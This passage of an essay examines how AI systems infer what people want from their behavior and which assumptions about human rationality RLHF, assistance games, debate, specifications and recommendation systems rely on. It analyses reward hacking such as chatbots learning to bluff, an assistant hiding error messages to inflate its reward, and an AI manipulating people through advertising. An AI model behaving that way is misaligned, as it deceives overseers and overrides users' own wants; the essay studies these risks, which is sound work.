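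An AI can't use behavior to correct a wrong division between wants and mistakes, so it keeps whichever division it starts with. The list of emotions doesn't provide the division either. When someone smashes their phone in a rage, the rage may be part of what they want, or it may have made them act against what they want. Sarma and Hay say they leave out many controversies in neuroscience. In a later paper with Adam Safron, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they argue that researchers should validate the relevant findings before AI designers rely on them.

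### Judging one another

Values limit what people might want, but judgments about who is acting sensibly apply to the whole planner-reward pair, so they come closer to what the overseer needs. Since people often agree on these judgments, they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann say that these assumptions are "not learned from observations".

Some of these assumptions appear very early. *Dangerous Ground* reports experiments in which infants of 12 to 15 months expected others to avoid the danger of falling from a height. When someone risked a longer fall to reach a goal, the infants inferred that the person valued the goal more. This is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning. The inference works only if people dislike falling and pursue what they want, so infants who make it have already rejected the reversed account.

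Infants may also distinguish what someone meant to do from what happened. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes an experiment in which one rabbit opened the box where a desired toy had been, and another opened the box where it was now. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in its original box, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened that box. The preference was modest, at 57%, where 50% would mean no preference.

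It is less clear where these expectations come from. According to *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, four-month-olds already react to irrational actions, but only when the scene includes a barrier. This sensitivity could be innate or learned from watching people act efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann's phrase therefore seems slightly too strong. Their theorem shows that behavior can't justify the assumptions, but a child could still acquire them by copying adults' verdicts, much as children learn which words are rude, without seeing any evidence that the verdicts were correct.

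The infants' assumptions are also too limited to settle the commuter's case. An observer who assumes only that people pursue what they want efficiently will conclude from thirty purchases that the commuter loves doughnuts. To call the purchases a lapse, an adult has to add an assumption about temptation, and adults in different cultures may add different ones.

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in India and the United States to explain other people's bad behavior. According to *Social Cognitions*, a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, American adults more often mentioned the person's character, while Indian adults more often mentioned the situation. Fifteen-year-olds in the two countries also differed, but children of 8 and 11 didn't, which suggests that people learn some of these habits as they grow up. *Culture and Cause* found a similar difference between American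 and Chinese students when they explained social events, but none when they explained physical ones. Newspaper reports of the same crimes also focused more on the criminal's character in English and more on the circumstances in Chinese. The psychologist Angeline Lillard cautions that accounts of how people ordinarily understand minds draw mainly on evidence from European Americans, so researchers may have mistaken some local habits for universal ones.

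Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller as evidence that judgments of rationality vary, which is one of their reasons for Conjecture 9. The study supports this only indirectly, because explaining an action is different from judging whether it was a mistake. "They love doughnuts" and "they have no willpower" both explain the commuter's action by character, but they imply opposite errands for the assistant. "The smell was too much for them" blames circumstance instead, yet it implies the same thing as "they have no willpower", that the assistant should choose another street. Two cultures could therefore disagree about whether character or circumstance explains an action while agreeing about every mistake. A more direct test would describe the same actions to people in many countries and ask which were mistakes.

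### When is agreement enough?

Even if that test found almost complete agreement, it wouldn't follow that the shared judgments were right. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warns AI researchers against the naturalistic fallacy, which here means concluding that something is good because people value it. The paper proposes anchoring AI systems in normative concepts of intrinsic value instead. But someone would have to choose those concepts, and we would probably test their choice against the judgments we already share.

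People can also agree because they all make the same error. In a town where everyone believed in the gambler's fallacy, nobody would criticize a neighbor for betting on tails after six heads. An outsider could show that the town was wrong by flipping the coin many times, but there is no comparable test in the doughnut case.

On the other hand, it may be a mistake to look for anything beyond agreement. If an overseer only wants a pair that fits human judgments about rationality, widespread agreement is the right evidence, and a language model that has learned people's judgments from their writing might supply a lot of it.

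Agreement about what counts as a mistake is enough for an overseer that only has to run errands without doing anything absurd. Almost everyone would want a lost umbrella back, so an assistant can return it without settling what makes losing it a mistake. Agreement is a poorer guide for an overseer that has to do better than people do. Someone managing a city's pension fund might avoid every gamble, and voters who are also drawn to certainty would approve. An overseer that learned what counts as a mistake from those voters would favor certainty too.

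Even when other people agree, they may also be wrong about the person the assistant serves. Someone who gives most of their savings to strangers might look irrational to people in all 61 countries and still be doing exactly what they want. The assistant could use the common judgment as a default and drop it when the person understands the consequences and still disagrees. But that rule is another normative assumption, and people from different cultures would probably disagree about it, particularly if the savings were meant to support the person's parents.

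## Which assumptions do alignment methods rely on?

Developers already train AI systems on ratings, instructions, arguments and clicks, although no one has settled which human actions are mistakes. Each of these methods assumes a planner, though few people who use them describe it that way. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on training from human feedback rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, even though the two are closely related.

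| Method | How it assumes people choose | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Training on comparisons | They pick the better answer, apart from random noise | The AI learns to produce whatever sways raters |
| Assistance games | As the designer's model of the human specifies | The AI can become certain of the wrong goal |
| Debate | They judge better after hearing both sides | More argument makes their verdicts worse |
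| Written specifications | They say roughly what they want | The AI carries out instructions people give by mistake |
| Learning from usage | They use what is good for them | The AI encourages habits people regret |
| Language models as interpreters | As the model's training leads it to expect | The AI takes lapses for wants |

### Training on human comparisons

Chatbot developers often pay people to compare two answers and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer A a number r(A), and train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The standard formula linking the numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

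P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the probability depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B).

If raters choose this way, enough comparisons determine the value of every possible course of events, up to an added constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a proof of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Each percentage corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so an overseer can calculate the differences from the choices and work out the best policy.

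The arguments for this planner are mostly about convenience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list advantages such as the adjustable β and the fact that the formula also describes someone who must spend energy to find out which option is better. These are good reasons to try the formula first, but they aren't evidence that raters' errors are random.

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question. Raters value an honest "I don't know" at 1 and a wrong guess at 0, but a confident tone adds 1.5 to the guess's appeal. They will pick the guess 62% of the time, so the reward model will score it 0.5 higher than the honest answer, and training will teach the chatbot to bluff. More generally, if raters value each answer A at r(A) and a bias adds b(A) to its appeal, the reward model learns r(A) + b(A). This sum fits the choices perfectly, so more ratings will never expose the bias. The same ratings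 could also come from people who truly value a confident guess because it gives them something to act on.

Horter and colleagues try to remove such biases by lowering β for suspicious comparisons. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Suppose three raters in four prefer the guess, and the method gives their comparisons a β of 0.2 and the others a β of 0.9. The three then carry a combined weight of 0.6 against 0.9, so the reward model favors the honest answer.

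In Horter and colleagues' tests, where simulated raters usually preferred the biased answer by three to one, this training made models choose the unbiased answer significantly more often. But every question had a known best answer that defined the bias. Lambert's example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish has no known best answer. Even when there was one, the bias detector sometimes pointed in the wrong direction, and the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find out where to reverse its sign.

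Raters may not hold firm preferences about the answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 50 people for choice blindness by secretly swapping some of the chatbot answers they had picked for ones they had rejected. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many raters would have been nearly as content with the opposite label. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary labeling.

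Developers could easily miss the damage from bad labels. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels used to train a small reward model, the model still predicted more than 61% of comparisons correctly. Yet reversing about 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. With half the labels reversed, picking the top-scoring answer out of 64 was no better than picking one at random, but the top answer's score still rose as the number of answers increased.

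### Raters who see only part of what happened

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that raters know what they are judging. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, an untouched computer is worth 0, and a rater who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The rater then values a log without an error message at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so with a β of 1 they prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time. Hiding the message raises the assistant's reward by 4 but leaves the computer no better off.

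Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which the AI sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, such as by cluttering the log with detail. They prove that a policy must show at least one of these problems if it was trained on raters' comparisons and is worse than the best policy, provided that a given course of events always looks the same to raters.

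An overseer that knows what raters believe can correct for their mistakes about what an AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater thinks happened. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. An overseer that knows they thought the hand was holding the ball can infer that they like grasping and reward grasping instead.

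Sometimes the correction leaves several answers open. A value of −1 for the silent log shows only that

0.8 × (value of an untouched computer) + 0.2 × (value of a failure) = −1

Values of 0 and −5 fit, but so do −2 and 3. Ratings of visible errors rule out the second pair by showing that a failure is worth −5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs about what they see are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. But their proof assumes the overseer knows everything about how people give feedback except how much people value each feature. Nobody can write down that knowledge exactly, so Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate version from a large AI model, which they haven't yet tested.

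### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed modeling assistance as a game between a human who knows the reward function and an AI that doesn't. Both try to maximize the human's reward, so the AI has a reason to ask before it acts.

Suppose an assistant thinks the commuter is equally likely to want doughnuts or to want to eat well. Reserving a doughnut gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so reserving one without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 0.5 on average if the commuter answers truthfully, because the assistant then reserves a doughnut only when the commuter wants one.

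The value of asking depends on the assistant's model of how people answer. Lang and colleagues point out that both assistance methods and RLHF require designers to specify how the human chooses actions. If the assistant asks outside the bakery whether the commuter wants doughnuts, a weak-willed commuter who wants to eat well may still say yes. An assistant that assumes truthful answers will then be certain that the commuter wants doughnuts and will have no reason to ask again.

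The designer could allow for this by assuming a 40% chance that a commuter who wants to eat well always says yes at the bakery. One yes then raises the assistant's credence that the commuter wants doughnuts from 50% to 71%, and a year of hearing yes every evening raises it no further. This assistant stays appropriately unsure, but the 71% depends on the assumed 40%, which the designer can't check against the commuter's answers.

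### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help people judge work that they can't check themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. The three hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Biechy and colleagues say that debate, like RLHF, assumes that people's choices reflect their true preferences. For questions of fact, debate needs only the narrower assumption that judges' errors shrink as the arguments improve.

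A 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, and debates between language models raised the judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%.

The assumption can fail if judges weigh the two sides unequally. Suppose that in each round, the honest argument multiplies a judge's odds on the right answer by 3 and the misleading argument divides them by 2. Starting from even odds, ten rounds lead to about 58 to 1 in favor of the right answer. If the judge dislikes that answer, so that each honest argument multiplies the odds by only 1.5, ten rounds lead to about 18 to 1 in favor of the wrong one.

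Replacing the human judge with a language model may not help, because the model might favor whichever debater insists the most. When Wu put explicit social pressure on language models that had just compared two answers, the typical model abandoned its verdict about 91% of the time.

Khan and colleagues could score their judges because each question had a correct answer. But two debaters could agree on every fact about the commuter and still disagree about whether the purchase was a lapse, so the judge would have to rely on their own standard of what counts as a lapse.

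### Constitutions and specifications

Some developers write down how an AI should behave. In the constitutional method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses written principles to compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to act. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values.

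This assumption is about what people say, and it is usually sensible. Someone who asks for a train timetable almost certainly wants one. But the word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and to recognize them, a model must include some account of how people come to ask for things they don't want. Suppose the commuter says on Sunday, "Don't let me buy doughnuts this week," and on Tuesday at six, "Reserve me a doughnut." Both are instructions, and choosing between them raises the same problem as choosing between the commuter's conflicting reports.

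Instructions also leave out what people assume the system already knows. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes someone who gives instructions for paying a bill but wants the payment scheduled for a later date on a credit card. It proposes letting a language model see the person's plan and ask unlimited questions. In the experiments, a second language model with more information about the person's goals answers them. The method should work well when people know what they want but haven't said it, but the commuter may not have a settled answer.

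Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of being aligned with individual preferences. The people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant might reserve the doughnut and mention the diet once. This approach has the advantage that the assistant doesn't have to decide what the commuter really wants. But a commuter who needed firmer advice would keep buying doughnuts, and someone has to decide whether a good assistant would be that firm.

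### Learning from what people use

Many systems learn from what people click, watch or buy. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, designers of recommendation systems often aim to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that these are the most rewarding. An app that learned this way from thirty doughnut purchases would send the commuter an offer at five to six every evening.

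In a 2025 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had chosen and about the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility toward the other political side than the newest posts did, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but might also have shown users fewer posts they disagreed with. People's clicks and answers can therefore imply different preferences, and favoring either requires an assumption about which is mistaken.

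Chatbots can learn from usage too. Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although users often don't see the web pages an answer is based on. Biechy and colleagues describe a loop in which a chatbot trained for approval repeats a user's false assumptions, the user approves, and the assumptions go uncorrected.

Language models are not a reliable substitute for data about users. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares the qualities language models associate with engaging answers to real engagement on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but often didn't match what users responded to, and the models may have given too much weight to explicit logical presentation.

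### Language models as judges of what people want

An overseer can also use a language model to interpret someone's behavior. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a method in which the model lists preferences the person might have, estimates how likely each would be to lead to various actions, and then updates on what the person does. The planner is whatever the language model has learned about people. Suppose it estimates that someone who wants to eat well would buy a doughnut 5% of the time and a doughnut lover would buy one 90% of the time. A single purchase then favors the doughnut lover by 18 to 1. If the model raises the 5% to 45% to allow for temptation, the ratio falls to 2 to 1.

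*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with people's choices in thousands of pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that strategy. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what the humans had chosen.

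Liu and colleagues also had models infer preferences from other people's choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. This is encouraging if the goal is to match human judgment, but people tend to interpret one another as more rational than they are, so the model may be making the same error.

A number-guessing game shows the same tendency. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational all guess 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost to people because they played "too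 smart". The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

Stronger models have replaced these, and recent studies have looked more at the models' own choices than at their predictions about people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a rational maximizer would. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4, choices between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat. In economic theory, this framing makes people care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and framing that the researchers could analyze showed both changes. An overseer that asked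 a model to stand in for the commuter might therefore predict the choice correctly but misidentify the reason for it, and so predict incorrectly when the price changed.

Language models can also infer a preference from a choice that doesn't show one. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice isn't evidence of which currency people like. The models still came to favor Tenits in their own choices. They also copied loss aversion from reports that called it a bias, so an overseer can't assume that a model will correct for a bias just because it has been told about it.

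### When the AI changes the person

An AI can also change the behavior it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they like the advertised products.

In this model, the AI acts first. It can leave the person alone or make them follow a policy that maximizes some other reward function of the AI's choosing. Here, overriding a person's reward function R means putting the person in a situation where their behavior has high regret as measured by R.

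Three planner-reward pairs predict what the human does, whether or not the AI influences them. In the first, the human still wants R, but the AI's influence has broken their planner. In the second, the human is always rational and has a "twisted" reward function, which equals R if the AI leaves them alone and the reward function the AI chose if it doesn't. The third combines the twisted reward function with the broken planner, so the AI happens to push the human into doing exactly what they want.

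Suppose the commuter's real wants are hard to satisfy, so even perfect choices give them a reward of only 9 in a month. An advertising campaign could make them crave plastic key rings, which are easy to supply. Their monthly reward would then be 30 under the key-ring reward function but 8 under their original one.

| What the AI believes | Value of leaving them alone | Value of advertising |
|---|---|---|
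| Advertising breaks the commuter's planner | 9 | 8 |
| The commuter is always rational | 9 | 30 |
| 95% the first, 5% the second | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI in the second row treats the craving as something the person really wants, so it counts manipulation as serving them very well. The third AI gives that view only a 5% probability but still advertises, because the expected value of advertising is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.1. It can also search for the craving that is easiest to satisfy, so small errors in its beliefs about planners may be enough to make it choose manipulation.

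An AI that knows the right reward function still has an incentive to override the person. If the commuter wants to eat well but has a weak will, an AI that knows both facts can still score higher by taking control and making them choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this problem and that their formalism doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. Their definition of overriding also has no neutral starting point, so an assistant that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them, which seems too broad.

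### How far correction can help

The best defense of current methods is that an assistant rarely needs a complete account of what someone wants. On a typical day, the commuter's assistant might look up trains, pay a bill and translate a letter, and it should do these tasks the same way whether the commuter loves doughnuts or can't resist them. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it "often acceptable" to treat people's choices as their preferences, though they warn against concluding that someone who fails at a goal wanted to fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their aims against one another.

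People can also correct an assistant's mistakes. If it wrongly steers a doughnut lover away from the bakery and they complain the next morning, the regret is 1 instead of 30. Designers can also build a system to stop whenever someone tells it to, without inferring what they want from the order. This protects people even from an AI that uses the reversed account, which might otherwise take "stop" as a reason to continue.

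Requiring an AI to always obey conflicts with the aim of improving on human choices, because the AI will also obey the weak-willed commuter. In a 2017 paper, Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that a robot shouldn't always obey an irrational person if it is to serve that person's preferences best. Lambert notes that maximizing a utility function may also conflict with accepting correction. For most errands, obedience seems safer, since giving in to a weak-willed request usually does little harm.

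Correction depends on people noticing mistakes and objecting to the right things. Outside the bakery, the doughnut lover and the weak-willed commuter may both complain about a detour, so the assistant has to decide whether to act on the complaint or wait to hear from them at breakfast. People also miss problems. Wu's raters usually failed to notice that they were defending an answer they had rejected, and people can't object to an error message they never see. If an AI manages a city's pension fund, the first clear sign of a mistake may not appear for thirty years, when it is too late to undo the damage.

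The AI may also affect whether people object. After a year of detours, the commuter might lose interest in doughnuts and thank the assistant. We could not tell from their thanks whether the assistant had helped them do what they always wanted or had changed what they wanted.
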